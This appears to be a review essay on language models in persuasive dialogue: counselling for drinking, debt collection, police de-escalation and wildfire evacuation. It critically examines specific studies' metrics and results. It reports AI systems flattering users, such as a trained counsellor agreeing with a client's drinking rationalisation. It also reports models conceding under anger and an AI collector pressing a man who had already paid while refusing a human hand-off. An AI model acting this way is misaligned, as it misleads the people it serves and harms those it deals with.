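One test client said much the same thing about beer as the woman above. The original model answered that "five or six beers in one evening can still be binge drinking" and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model said, "That's a good point," and agreed that the way someone drinks matters more than the total. The judge lowered the persistence score only from 3 to 2. The scale's wording allows a score of 0 for a reply that endorses the client's argument, so the judge may have been lenient.

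The extra instruction was a single sentence telling the model to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. It improved attunement far more than any of the training did. It is less certain whether it also protected persistence. Its persistence score of 0.45 is not significantly below 0.5, but the interval also includes 0.40, the score from training against confrontation.

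Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of persistence comes from the preference training and not from attunement itself. The model that only imitated good replies complicates this explanation, because it was trained without rejected replies and still had the lowest persistence in the table. Copying the good replies may have contributed to the loss, since the prompt that generated many of those replies called for at most one gentle question or reflection pointing towards change, with an instruction not to force one into every reply.

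Training Qwen3-8B not to give in changed almost nothing, even though it had nearly as many training pairs for this (499) as for confrontation (527). The model seldom gave in to begin with, so making it do so even less left its usual replies unchanged. The researchers saw a similar result when they trained only on failures scripted by another model. Qwen3-8B learned to rank the preferred reply higher in about 80 per cent of pairs, but its own replies barely changed until the rejected examples included some it had written itself.

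For the other two models, the sets of replies that gave in were small, with 20 pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama, so they are a weak test. Llama may even have become slightly less persistent, since its trained version won 17 comparisons on persistence, lost 36 and tied 89.

Chen and colleagues recommend training against both failures, but their model trained on an even mixture performed between the two versions trained against only one. That is unsurprising if half the mixture taught the model to avoid something it hardly ever did.

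Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the same loss in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* but choose the pairs more strictly. Their model judge scores replies on encouraging change talk, handling sustain talk and empathy, and also considers how the conversation goes afterwards. A preferred reply must score at least as well as the rejected one on all three scales and better on at least one. The thresholds in the AnnoMI study seem to allow pairs in which the preferred reply scores 2 on persistence and the rejected one scores 3, which rewards the model for persisting less.

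Long and colleagues also train the simulated client to say whatever the coach handles worst, so the practice gets harder as the coach improves. They report that their coach outperformed carefully prompted leading models and versions in which only the coach or only the client learned. They did not measure persistence separately, so their results do not show whether the stricter rule prevents the trade.

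### How far the result holds

After training against confrontation, persistence fell in all nine training runs, to 0.40 in Qwen3, 0.39 in Qwen2.5 and 0.38 in Llama. Attunement was less consistent, at 0.61 in Qwen3, 0.51 in Qwen2.5 and 0.55 in Llama. Qwen2.5 had confronted clients most often and so had the most room to improve, but its attunement did not clearly improve, and its persistence fell to about the same level as in the other models.

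Qwen3 changed mainly by no longer pushing clients, while Llama reflected clients' words more often, in 66 per cent of replies, up from 54 per cent.

All of these figures depend on model judges, so three people with two years of counselling training scored a sample of 96 replies. They agreed moderately on attunement (0.42 on average) but hardly at all on persistence (0.13). Two of the three agreed well on persistence (0.65), but the third gave high scores to pushy replies and so disagreed with both. Chen and colleagues say that this coder confused persistence with pushiness. But the judge's instructions allow a lecture to score 3 on persistence, so the coder's reading was not obviously wrong.

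When the coders compared replies in pairs, as the judge did for the main results, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 76 per cent of the decided cases for persistence and 71 per cent for attunement. This agreement makes the general direction of the result believable, but not the exact size of the effects.

People can agree more closely when rating replies to resistance. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had licensed counsellors with more than ten years' experience rate 3,836 real replies from online counselling in China. After training with a detailed manual, the counsellors reached agreement of 0.74 to 0.77 on four scales: respect for autonomy, taking the client's side, emotional resonance and giving the conversation direction. The scales do not measure persistence towards a particular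 change, which may be harder to judge from a single reply.

Their ratings also show that the task is hard for people. Only 13 per cent of the human counsellors' replies showed strong respect for autonomy, 7 per cent showed strong emotional resonance, and 41 per cent gave the conversation no useful direction. A model that falls short of the ideal may still do as well as many working counsellors.

### Larger models with better instructions

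The small models' plain prompt may explain much of their confrontational behaviour. Jha and colleagues gave ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and GPT-4.1, a detailed prompt on motivational interviewing. The models replied to clients in 96 transcripts that the researchers had prepared to allow plenty of good technique. Two trained raters found that no model confronted clients or did anything else the method forbids.

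The three best models then wrote replies for 34 real sessions from an addiction clinic in India. In their replies, 96 per cent of reflections added meaning to what the client had said, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7. The models' replies were also longer, with a median of 27 to 46 words against 7 for the psychiatrist, who was speaking to a patient and had less freedom to compose a polished paragraph.

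The study measures technique but cannot show whether models adapt over a conversation, because the clients' words were fixed. Even if a model's reply would have angered the client, the next line of the transcript was still the client's response to the psychiatrist. The test of the small models has a similar limit because it scored one reply at a time. A counsellor may let a point go in one turn to return to it later, and a judge who sees only that turn will count it as giving in.

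### Simulated clients who answer back

Simulated clients let researchers study whole conversations, but they are often too easy to persuade. Zhu and colleagues built three counsellors from GPT-5.2 to help people stop smoking and tested them on simulated clients based on 83 real smokers. One was deliberately confrontational, the second had a standard motivational interviewing prompt, and the third also received a running account of the client's state and chose its strategy to match.

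With ordinary simulated clients, even the confrontational counsellor obtained a commitment to change in 89 per cent of conversations, compared with 94 per cent for the standard counsellor and 100 per cent for the state-aware one. Judged by these scores alone, arguing with smokers would seem to work nearly as well as listening to them.

The researchers then built a stricter client. It would not discuss next steps until it had voiced reasons for and against change and its change talk clearly outweighed its sustain talk. It ended the conversation if the counsellor kept asking for a commitment too early. With these clients, the confrontational counsellor never succeeded, the standard one succeeded in 23 per cent of conversations, and the state-aware one in 99 per cent.

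Both counsellors used the same model and the same basic prompt, so the gap between 23 and 99 per cent suggests that adapting helps. But the program that ran the client gave the state-aware counsellor information that a real counsellor has to work out. Confrontation also failed partly because the rules made the client refuse or argue back whenever the counsellor confronted it. The experiment shows that a model can adapt well when it knows the client's state and the client rewards the right response, but not how often real smokers behave like that. The stricter clients still invented facts about themselves in 47 per cent of their turns, compared with 7 per cent for real smokers.

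*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models respond to resistance. The researchers compared how 19 counsellor models behaved with cooperative and with resistant simulated clients in cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the beliefs behind a person's distress. A model judge gave the highest scores to general models such as GPT-5.4. These models changed strategy with resistant clients, explaining more psychology and asking for more information.

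Qin and colleagues interpret this as the models avoiding the resistance instead of addressing it. They may be right, but asking a resistant client for more information can also be good practice, and a label such as "asks for information" does not distinguish between the two. The researchers also say that human experts' ratings contradict the model judge's, but the experts rated six specialised systems and never rated GPT-5.4 working on its own.

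One measure estimates how closely each reply depends on what the client has just said, giving the most weight to unexpected remarks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 with cooperative clients and 1.15 with resistant ones, while Gemini 3.1 fell from 0.93 to 0.37. The estimates can be unstable in short conversations, but if the measure is sound, leading models differ widely in how they respond to resistance.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated client to resist in the ways that counsellors describe, and experts rated how well general and specialised models handled the resistance. The client resisted in roughly 38 to 52 per cent of turns, depending on the counsellor. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-5.1 scored 2.04, close to the best specialised model at 2.14, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.82. These respectable scores give little support to the idea that large general models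 succeed only by avoiding client resistance.

### Working out what matters to the client

Some systems assess the client before they reply. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) describes a counsellor that estimates how ready the client is to change, looks for a topic that might motivate them, and then picks a strategy. In 190 conversations with simulated clients, the system motivated 53.1 per cent of them to change. GPT-4o, the model it runs on, motivated 31.5 per cent with a plain prompt.

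Most of the gain came from searching for a topic. A version that chose strategies without estimating readiness or searching for topics succeeded with 37.9 per cent of clients. Estimating readiness raised this only to 38.4 per cent, although the estimates were right 93 per cent of the time. Adding the topic search raised it to 53.1 per cent. Without the search, the models mostly kept to a few topics such as health and relationships, even with clients who cared more about money, education or trouble with the law. The result fits the advice to find out first what could make flu matter to Owen.

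The system was slow, at about 33 seconds a turn. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write private notes on the client's beliefs, wishes, feelings and trust, which GPT-4o then used to compose its reply. Each turn took about five seconds, and the method succeeded with 46.8 per cent of clients. GPT-4o succeeded with only 33.2 per cent when it was told to reason step by step, without training in what to think about.

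These success rates come from conversations in which the same old model played both counsellor and client, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting results with people. In the 2025 study, experts rated the model counsellor 3.68 out of 5 for encouraging change talk, compared with 4.06 for good human counsellors, and complained that it asked too many questions.

### Whose goal it is

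Persistence counts as a virtue in these studies because the client chose the goal. Someone who books a session about drinking has asked for help with it, and a counsellor who drops the subject at the first objection lets them down. Marta never asked to discuss vaccination, so the nurse does not have this reason to persist. Chen and colleagues therefore do not assume that their scales apply where somebody else sets the goal. Conceding too much to a debtor mainly hurts the lender, and when a model is arguing for a falsehood, its concessions may benefit the other person.

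Even in counselling, the goal may not be entirely the client's. Some people come because a partner, an employer or a court has told them to. In the AnnoMI experiment, a language model used the first six turns of each transcript to write a description of what the client had come to discuss. The counsellor models took the client's goal from that description.

Clients can also change their minds. A woman who has talked through her drinking may decide that she is content with five or six beers, and in motivational interviewing that decision is hers. A counsellor who accepted it and moved on would score 0 for persistence.

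## Hostile and evasive counterparts in debt collection and de-escalation

A debt collector deals with people like Marta and Jun all day, on behalf of a lender who sets the goal. Some debtors shout, some promise money and never send it, and many cannot pay in full. Unlike the nurse, the collector can make concessions by cutting the debt or spreading out the payments, and researchers can measure these concessions in money.

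In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a test called DebtBench from 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors. The financial technology company that supplied the conversations did not allow them to be published, so the researchers used language models to turn them into profiles of invented debtors. They made 11,000 profiles and kept 1,000 for testing. Each profile describes the debtor's finances, temperament, way of speaking, knowledge of the law and credit records, and setbacks such as losing a job. In the test, one language model (Qwen3-32B) plays the debtor and another plays the collector.

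The researchers also drew up lists of strategies from the real conversations. The list for debtors has eight: explain their difficulties honestly, propose terms, plead hardship, blame something outside their control, give vague answers, agree without meaning to pay, confront the collector angrily, or threaten to complain to a regulator. Marta would probably use the last two, and Jun would give vague answers or agree without meaning to pay.

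Collectors have nine strategies. They can check who they are talking to, explain who they are, ask about finances, acknowledge feelings, state the facts, challenge delay, appeal to the debtor's sense of responsibility, warn of legal action, or negotiate terms. The researchers instructed every collector to name one strategy at each turn, to hold firm on discounts, and to ask for at least a quarter of the debt up front.

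Collectors need to read a debtor correctly to choose the right strategy. One real debtor answered a warning about credit records with "I don't care. Don't use that to threaten me." The researchers labelled this as a poor sense of responsibility, which might lead a collector to lecture the debtor about duty. But the debtor's second sentence sounds more like reactance, and a lecture would probably make that worse.

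### Replying to one debtor

Kelly, one of the invented debtors, earns 180 yuan a day and has 2,500 yuan in assets. She says her employer has delayed her wages. The collector asks about her income and expenses, then asks about her expenses again. She answers both times and adds, "Can you stop pushing me?" The collector says that it understands, but that delay will only make things worse.

That reply suits Kelly badly because it puts more pressure on someone who has just objected to pressure, and it treats her late wages as stalling. Offering her 20 per cent off would also be a mistake, because she has no cash this month and a smaller debt would not make her wages arrive sooner.

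A better reply might be, "You've answered my questions, so I'll stop asking. When do you expect your wages? We could set a first payment for the day after." The collector stops pressing Kelly but still asks for payment. If Kelly had cheerfully agreed to everything, as Jun might, the collector could focus less on calming her and more on settling a date and an amount.

### Agreement rates and types of debtor

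DebtBench counts a conversation as a success if the two sides agree within the turn limit on a discount, the size and date of a first payment, and the number of monthly instalments. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 89 per cent. The rate was 52 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and twelve of the 16 models were below 75 per cent. These models are old by late-2026 standards. The version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and the newest of the others came out in 2025.

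A second measure, the collection rate, is the average share of the original debt that the agreements would recover, with failed conversations counting as zero. Dividing the collection rate by the success rate gives the average share recovered when an agreement is reached, and the rest of the debt is the average discount. The last column of the table uses this calculation.

| Type of debtor | Share of test profiles | Success, average of all models | Success, GPT-4o | Average discount when they agreed, all models |
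|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 6% | 86% | 98% | 3.1% |
| Helpless | 25% | 80% | 98% | 4.2% |
| Avoidant | 31% | 65% | 92% | 3.6% |
| Confrontational | 38% | 53% | 79% | 6.2% |

Confrontational debtors were the hardest to reach agreement with, but those who did agree got about twice the discount that cooperative debtors got. The collectors may have been giving in to the debtors' anger, but the debtor profiles also differ in income and debt, so ability to pay could explain some of the gap.

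These figures show that results depend on the debtor, but the same would be true if the collector read from a script. The evidence on adaptation comes mainly from the transcripts. Yang and colleagues found that o1-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, often kept asking hostile or evasive debtors factual questions instead of calming them first. They conclude that reasoning models are too rigid for this work. Yet o1-mini ranked fifth of the 16 models, so its rigidity cannot have hurt its performance much compared with most of the others.

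### Conceding to reach agreement

Yang and colleagues also conclude that most models concede too much, and they illustrate this with Leo, an unemployed debtor who asks for 10 per cent off. Qwen3-8B agreed at once. When Leo said the first payment was still too high, the model lowered it from 20 to 15 per cent of the debt and doubled the repayment period to 12 months. DebtGPT, the researchers' trained version of Qwen3-8B, refused the discount but let Leo pay 20 per cent within two weeks and the rest over 12 months.

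If Leo owed 10,000 yuan, Qwen3-8B's agreement would recover 9,000, with 1,350 of it in the first two weeks. DebtGPT's would recover all 10,000, with 2,000 in the first two weeks. Each counts as one success. A collector could raise its success rate simply by offering everyone the largest discount allowed, which is 30 per cent. (The paper's summary of Leo's case gives Qwen3-8B's discount as 20 per cent, but the conversation shows 10.)

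The reason for low collection rates is clearer for Leo than in the overall results. Every model gave him an average discount of between about 2 and 7 per cent, so low rates came mostly from conversations that ended without agreement. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had a success rate of 51.9 per cent and a collection rate of 50.8 per cent. Models may have conceded more by accepting small first payments and long repayment periods, which the collection rate does not measure.

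The researchers also point out that debtors could afford more than nine in ten of the agreements, which they take as a sign that collectors were too lenient. But their test of whether a debtor can keep up the instalments is very easy to pass:

0.95 × daily income × 30 × number of months ≥ debt left after the discount and first payment

A plan therefore counts as sustainable even if it takes 95 per cent of the debtor's income. Kelly earns about 5,400 yuan a month, so a plan with monthly instalments of 5,130 yuan would pass and leave her about 270 yuan to live on.

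GPT-4o reached agreement with 98 per cent of helpless debtors, and about one in ten of those agreements failed even this test. These debtors were among the easiest to persuade and the most likely to accept a plan they could not keep up. Such a plan still counts as a good result in both the success rate and the collection rate, which is calculated as if the debtor will make every payment.

### How DebtGPT learned to look ahead

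To train DebtGPT, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write several replies at each turn. A model judge ranked them for respect and empathy, openness about the terms, and whether the proposal was workable. The judge ranked each set twice, with the replies listed in opposite orders, because a reply's place in the list can affect how a model judge ranks it.

The researchers then simulated the rest of the conversation for each of the best few replies. They scored each ending on how good the agreement was for the lender and how well the collector had treated the debtor. Replies that led to better endings became the preferred replies in direct preference optimization, the method Chen and colleagues used to train counsellors.

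The researchers also trained a version that skipped the simulation and learned only from the judge's ranking. The discounts in the table come from the same calculation as before.

| Version | Success rate | Collection rate | Average discount when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 73.2% | 69.4% | 5.2% |
| Trained on the judge's ranking only | 77.3% | 65.4% | 15.4% |
| DebtGPT, with simulated endings | 84.1% | 79.5% | 5.4% |

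The version without simulation reached more agreements than the untrained model but recovered less money, because its average discount had tripled. This is the paper's best evidence that training can teach a model to concede too much. A discount looks kind and workable when each reply is judged separately, and its cost appears only in the final agreement. Similarly, models in the counselling experiment that learned to avoid confrontation also became less persistent.

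DebtGPT's gain came from reaching more agreements, since its average discount was no smaller than the untrained model's. Debtors' satisfaction, scored by a model judge, rose only from 7.17 to 7.29 out of 10. DebtGPT was also trained on simulated debtors and tested on another, so some of its skill may be specific to simulated debtors.

### Real borrowers

An agreement in DebtBench is only a promise to pay, and false agreement is one of the debtor's eight strategies. Results with real borrowers are less encouraging. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment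 than those called only by humans, and were more likely to miss later payments. Perhaps a promise to a machine feels less binding. The paper dates from March 2025, so its AI callers used older technology than today's models.

AI callers may have an advantage with people who avoid the phone out of shame. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports on research in 11 European countries, in which people reacted to scripted calls from a human or an AI voice. They felt less judged by the AI, but that doesn't mean they would be more likely to pay.

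Debtors may also resist because they are right. Futurism, drawing on an article in *Wired*, describes an AI voice agent that pursued a man called Ben over a $266 dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled. The agent asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer and at first refused to connect him to a human, who eventually confirmed that he had paid. The collectors in DebtBench were instructed to remember that debtors may exaggerate. A collector that treats every objection as something to overcome will keep pressing people who, like Ben, have already paid.

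### Switching with the debtor's emotion

*EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes the collector adapt, whereas DebtBench left that to the collector. After each message, a language model labels the debtor's emotion as joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise or neutral. The system then chooses an emotion for the collector's reply and adds it to the prompt.

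The system usually chooses the emotion of the collector's reply using a table of payoffs that the researchers based on psychological theory. When the debtor is angry, for example, the collector gets 2 points for a neutral or surprised reply, 1 for an angry reply and 0 for a fearful one, so the system avoids answering anger with anger.

If at least four of the debtor's last five messages show sadness, anger, fear or disgust, the system switches to a hidden Markov model. This is a statistical method for estimating something hidden from a series of things that can be observed. Here the hidden thing is which of four modes suits the negotiation: cooperative, confrontational, distressed or strategic. After each exchange, the system updates its estimate for every mode:

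new estimate ∝ P(latest emotions | mode) × Σ [P(mode | previous mode and emotions) × previous estimate]

The sum runs over all possible previous modes. Suppose it comes to 0.6 for cooperative and 0.4 for confrontational, and the debtor then sends an angry message. If such an exchange has a probability of 0.1 in cooperative mode and 0.3 in confrontational mode, the products are 0.06 and 0.12. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives new estimates of one third for cooperative and two thirds for confrontational. The system then picks the emotion with the best expected result across the modes. One angry message can change the collector's approach, but the estimates still depend on the earlier conversation.

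The researchers tested the system on simulated business debts, with GPT-4o-mini as the debtor. It helped most when the collector was a weaker model. With it, Llama-7B's success rate with ordinary debtors rose from 40 to 70 per cent. DeepSeek-7B's rose from 50 to 75 per cent with sad debtors and from 40 to 60 per cent with disgusted ones.

With angry debtors, the success rate stayed at 75 per cent for DeepSeek-7B and 100 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The agreed repayment times were shorter on average, but the margins of error overlapped. The paper reports 50 scenarios for each setting, but the samples may have been much smaller. 75 per cent of 50 is not a whole number, and the rates always move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 scenarios.

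Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 count unethical behaviour, and found less of it when collectors used the system. For example, psychological pressure by GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.35 to 0.20 instances per negotiation. One of the behaviours counted was false empathy, which covers sympathetic words without a meaningful concession. A collector who sympathises with Leo but refuses to give way would be unethical by that standard, although DebtBench treats this behaviour as close to ideal.

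### Emotion as a bargaining tool

The EQ-Negotiator experiments compared collectors with and without emotional guidance, so the gain could come from choosing the right emotion or from expressing any emotion. *EmoDistill*, a later study by the same group (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), included the comparison needed to separate these explanations. It scored each collector's utility from 0 to 100 by how close the final terms came to the collector's target, with a failed negotiation scoring 0.

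In 20 debt cases, a plain collector reached agreement 50 per cent of the time, with an average utility of 5.0. Adding a random emotion at each turn raised these figures to 85 per cent and 40.6. A trained program that chose the emotion based on the state of the negotiation raised them to 95 per cent and 63.6.

About three fifths of the gain in utility thus came from emotions chosen without regard to what the debtor had said. The rest may come from adapting to the debtor, although a program that always chose the same effective emotion could also beat random choice. When the researchers trained a small model to express the chosen emotions well, utility rose to 72.2 and agreement fell to 90 per cent. The trained model's utility was only 13.3 against a much smaller counterpart, so what it had learned did not work against every opponent.

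The same study shows that a high agreement rate can hide a poor result. In a task about scheduling hospital surgery, the program that chose emotions reached agreement in all 20 cases, but with a utility of zero.

Emotion can also work against the model. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a study of emotion in bargaining between models, angry buyers won larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached agreement, while happy buyers made the most deals and won the smallest concessions. The confrontational debtors in DebtBench also reached fewer agreements but won larger discounts.

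Some models give in to anger more readily than others. *EvoEmo* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini conceded more as a seller when buyers kept expressing anger or disgust, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded. But Gemini was still vulnerable when the researchers optimised the sequence of emotions that buyers expressed. Training a model to be agreeable may make it give in more readily, which would leave someone who bargains through it with a worse deal.

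### Calming angry people

A collector who neither gives in nor fights back still has to deal with the debtor's anger. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, tested whether a short set of instructions could help. The instructions were based on nonviolent communication, a method for handling conflict that puts understanding feelings and needs before solving problems. They told the model to avoid guessing at people's motives, acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, ask questions before giving advice, and leave decisions to the user.

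Simulated users brought the model everyday conflicts, such as disputes with colleagues or family. After five turns, a model judge scored the change in each user's hostility on a scale from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The table shows the results for the most resistant user, with 500 conversations in each condition.

| Model | Instructions | User became more hostile | No change | User became calmer |
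|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 64.4% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nonviolent | 56.4% | 17.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard | 70.0% | 8.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Nonviolent | 62.0% | 13.0% | 25.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 83.8% | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Nonviolent | 76.4% | 6.2% | 17.4% |

The instructions made escalation less common, but most of these users still ended up angrier than they began. With Llama and Qwen, the main change was from escalation to stalemate. Only Mistral calmed many more users than before.

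In one conversation, the model with standard instructions answered a complaint by listing practical solutions, and the user began to threaten "consequences". With the nonviolent instructions, the model followed the same order as hostage negotiators, acknowledging the user's frustration before suggesting remedies, and the user started to negotiate.

The experiment tests a gentler style rather than adaptation, because the model had the same instructions whatever the user did. The levels of resistance are also artificial. Sun and colleagues made users more resistant by having a larger model play them, rather than by writing a stubborn character, because they had noticed that larger models stayed more fixed on the original conflict. The users were also angry with somebody other than the model, whereas Marta is angry with the nurse, who also wants something from her.

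Simulated anger may be too mild. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 1,500 real encounters between police and civilians, averaging about 18 minutes each, from videos on social media. They used the transcripts to train small models to play the civilian, so that officers could practise calming people down.

Before training, these models were implausibly polite. When an officer shouted at the civilian to stop resisting, Qwen 2.5 replied, "Please calm down. I am not resisting." After training, it answered, "Get off me! I didn't do nothing!" A police instructor and a crisis specialist rated the trained model's realism at 4.28 out of 5, and the two untrained models they rated scored 2.31 or lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 3.90, so a capable model can play an angry person fairly well if it has examples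 to imitate.

This raises a doubt about tests in which an ordinary model plays the hostile party, since a collector may look skilled at calming debtors who were never very angry. DebtBench's profiles reduce this risk, and people with experience in finance rated its conversations at about 4 out of 5 for realism. DeEscalWild could have the opposite problem and include too many hostile encounters, because people are more likely to post dramatic ones on social media.

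DeEscalWild does not show which replies calm people down, because the researchers compared civilians rather than ways of speaking to them. Hasan and colleagues also leave open whether practising with their model would change how officers behave on the street.

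## Persuading residents to leave a wildfire

An emergency operator phoning people in the path of a wildfire has less time than a counsellor or a debt collector, and a resident who isn't persuaded may die. Some residents are busy and think they can leave later. Some doubt that the fire will reach them, or won't abandon a house they have prepared. Others want to leave but have no transport. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model persuades more of these residents if it chooses its style of persuasion again at each turn.

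The study built on an older simulation in which a human operator used drones, a ground vehicle and an AI assistant to find and evacuate the people of a small town. Experimenters played the residents by selecting recorded lines. The transcripts include successful and failed attempts at persuasion.

Five of the residents in the new study come from that simulation. Bob is working from home and does not want to be interrupted. Michelle is confident that her house will survive. Lindsay is babysitting two children and worries about taking them away without their parents' approval. Niki is at home with her husband and willing to follow instructions. Ross is stranded in a van with elderly passengers, some of whom cannot leave on their own.

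The researchers added five more residents. Mary is 77, has arthritis and a small dog, and cannot drive. Ben is a computer technician with a bike race on in the background. Ana looks after people at a senior centre. Tom wants to help others before he leaves, and Mia, who is 17, is absorbed in a robotics project.

Bob puts the request off much as Jun does, and Michelle disputes the danger. Ross hardly resists. He wants to leave, so giving him more reasons wastes his time. Success in this test therefore depends on arranging help as well as changing minds.

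### Choosing a style at each turn

DiPS (dialogue policy selection) chooses only the style and leaves the wording to a language model. It has five styles, each drawn from past conversations with one of the five original residents. Bob's style is for someone who needs to weigh the risk of staying against having to leave work, Lindsay's is for someone who needs reassurance, and Ross's is for someone who needs a vehicle.

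At each turn, a small program converts the resident's recent words into a list of numbers, so that remarks with similar meanings get similar numbers. A value function then uses those numbers to estimate how well each style would work from that point on. DiPS picks the style with the highest estimate:

zₜ = the style z with the largest Q(hₜ, z)

Here hₜ is the conversation up to turn t, and Q is the value function. The language model receives example exchanges in the chosen style and writes a reply of one to three sentences. DiPS chooses a style again after the resident answers.

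The value function learns from the old transcripts by reinforcement learning. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if the resident agrees to leave and 0 if not, and later rewards count for less. If each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, for example, agreement on the first turn is worth 1, on the third 0.81 and on the tenth 0.39. For each turn in a transcript, training moves Q(hₜ, z) towards this target:

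reward + γ × V(hₜ₊₁)

The discount γ is the 0.9 in the example. V estimates how well the conversation can go from the next turn if the operator uses one of the better styles found in the transcripts for similar situations. Simpler methods use the highest estimate for any style, including styles nobody has tried in that situation, and those estimates can be much too high. DiPS uses implicit Q-learning, which avoids this error. This is important because researchers can't create a real emergency to test the estimates.

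Suppose Ben first says, "I've got a deadline. Is it really that close?" After the operator replies, he says, "All right, but my neighbour can't drive and I'm not leaving her." The values in the table are invented.

| Style | Value after Ben mentions his deadline | Value after Ben mentions his neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Lindsay's | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Niki's | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Michelle's | 0.41 | 0.28 |
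| Ross's | 0.38 | 0.71 |

DiPS would start with Bob's style and explain why the deadline can wait. It would then switch to Ross's style and offer transport for the neighbour.

However, the training data give DiPS little chance to learn about switching styles. Each old conversation is labeled throughout with that resident's style, so the value function has no examples of a change halfway through, or of Bob hearing Lindsay's style. It may mostly learn which of the five original residents a new person sounds like. That could still help if people who talk like Bob need the same style of persuasion as he does.

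### From simulated residents to people

The researchers compared DiPS with two other operators. A plain model had only a short instruction to act as an emergency operator. A retrieval model also received examples from a single pool of successful operators' replies, not divided by style. All three operators used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, which also played the simulated residents. Conversations could last up to 15 turns.

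Zhang and colleagues then recruited people to play the residents in a text chat. Each participant picked a character, talked to all three operators in random order, and reported after each conversation whether the operator had convinced them to leave.

| Operator | Simulated residents who agreed | People playing residents who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| DiPS | 63% (17 of 27) | 79% (44 of 54) |
| Plain model | 81% (22 of 27) | 74% (42 of 54) |
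| Retrieval model | 78% (21 of 27) | 68% (35 of 54) |

DiPS came last with simulated residents and first with people. The percentages for people are averages over nine characters, so Tom, with two conversations per operator, counts as much as Lindsay, with 15. Counting every conversation equally gives 81 per cent for DiPS, 78 for the plain model and 65 for retrieval. The table leaves out Michelle, probably the hardest resident to persuade. Subtracting the table's counts from the totals for all ten simulated residents shows that she agreed in one of nine conversations.

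The researchers considered three explanations for the poor result with simulated residents. The simulated residents might not behave like people, the model might have too little information about the chosen style, or changing style might make the operator incoherent. In slides presenting the work, Zhang and colleagues say the human study showed that the simulator caused the poor result.

Some of the results support them. DiPS failed in all three conversations with the simulated Mary but convinced seven of the eight people who played her. Still, three conversations per simulated resident is a tiny sample, and when people played the residents, DiPS beat the plain model by only two conversations out of 54.

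The operators' prompts also differed in ways unrelated to choosing a style. DiPS received the last ten turns of the conversation, while the others received six. Only the DiPS prompt included an instruction to adapt the reply to what the resident had said. Either difference could account for a lead of two conversations.

The participants were also acting. Those playing Michelle's neighbours had no homes at risk, and they could agree to evacuate by typing a sentence, without having to leave home.

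It was difficult to decide whether a resident had agreed to leave. Human annotators labelled the outcomes of conversations with simulated residents, and a model judge gave the same label in 72 per cent of cases. The judge was stricter, counting 56 per cent of conversations as successes, compared with the annotators' 68 per cent. In one conversation, the operator promised Mary a van within 20 minutes and she agreed to wait. The annotator labelled this a success, but the judge labelled it "maybe", as the written instructions require when a resident is waiting for promised help.

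### Rebuilding the simulator

The researchers next revised the simulated residents so that their resistance was more like people's. Ross would now agree only if he heard a concrete transport plan, and Bob only if the operator compared the risk of staying with what he would lose by leaving work. They also simplified the judge's instructions, which raised its agreement with a human judge to about 90 per cent. Finally, they gave DiPS a written description of each style, including residents' likely concerns.

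With these changes, DiPS had a reported success rate of 92 per cent, compared with 88 for the plain model and 78 for retrieval. But the paper's results for individual residents average 90 per cent for DiPS, or 45 successes in 50 conversations (five with each of ten residents), against 44 for the plain model. DiPS succeeded in 22 of 25 conversations with the five residents whose transcripts had supplied its styles, against 20 for the plain model, and in 23 of 25 with the five new residents, against 24. It needed 11.2 turns on average, against 11.9 for the plain model.

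This result cannot independently confirm the human study, because the researchers revised the simulator after seeing DiPS win with people. In their slides, they deny tuning it to favour DiPS and say they encoded the resistance people had shown. But they gave the simulated residents specific needs at the same time as they gave DiPS descriptions of such needs. If simulated Bob now needs a particular comparison, a style description drawn from Bob's conversations has a good chance of supplying it.

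### Random and mismatched styles

The rebuilt simulator is more useful for testing whether the choice of style matters. The researchers ran versions in which the operator picked a style at random each turn. The table compares these with versions of DiPS that received the same kind of material, using the paper's results averaged over the ten residents.

| What the model received with the conversation | Style chosen by DiPS | Style chosen at random |
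|---|---|---|
| The style's description and its own examples | 90% | 68% |
| The style's own examples only | 84% | 67% |
| The style's description only | 80% | 70% |
| The style's description and examples from the shared pool | 86% | 71% |

The learned choice beat the random one in every row, by 10 to 22 percentage points. This is good evidence that DiPS was choosing sensibly, at least for these simulated residents.

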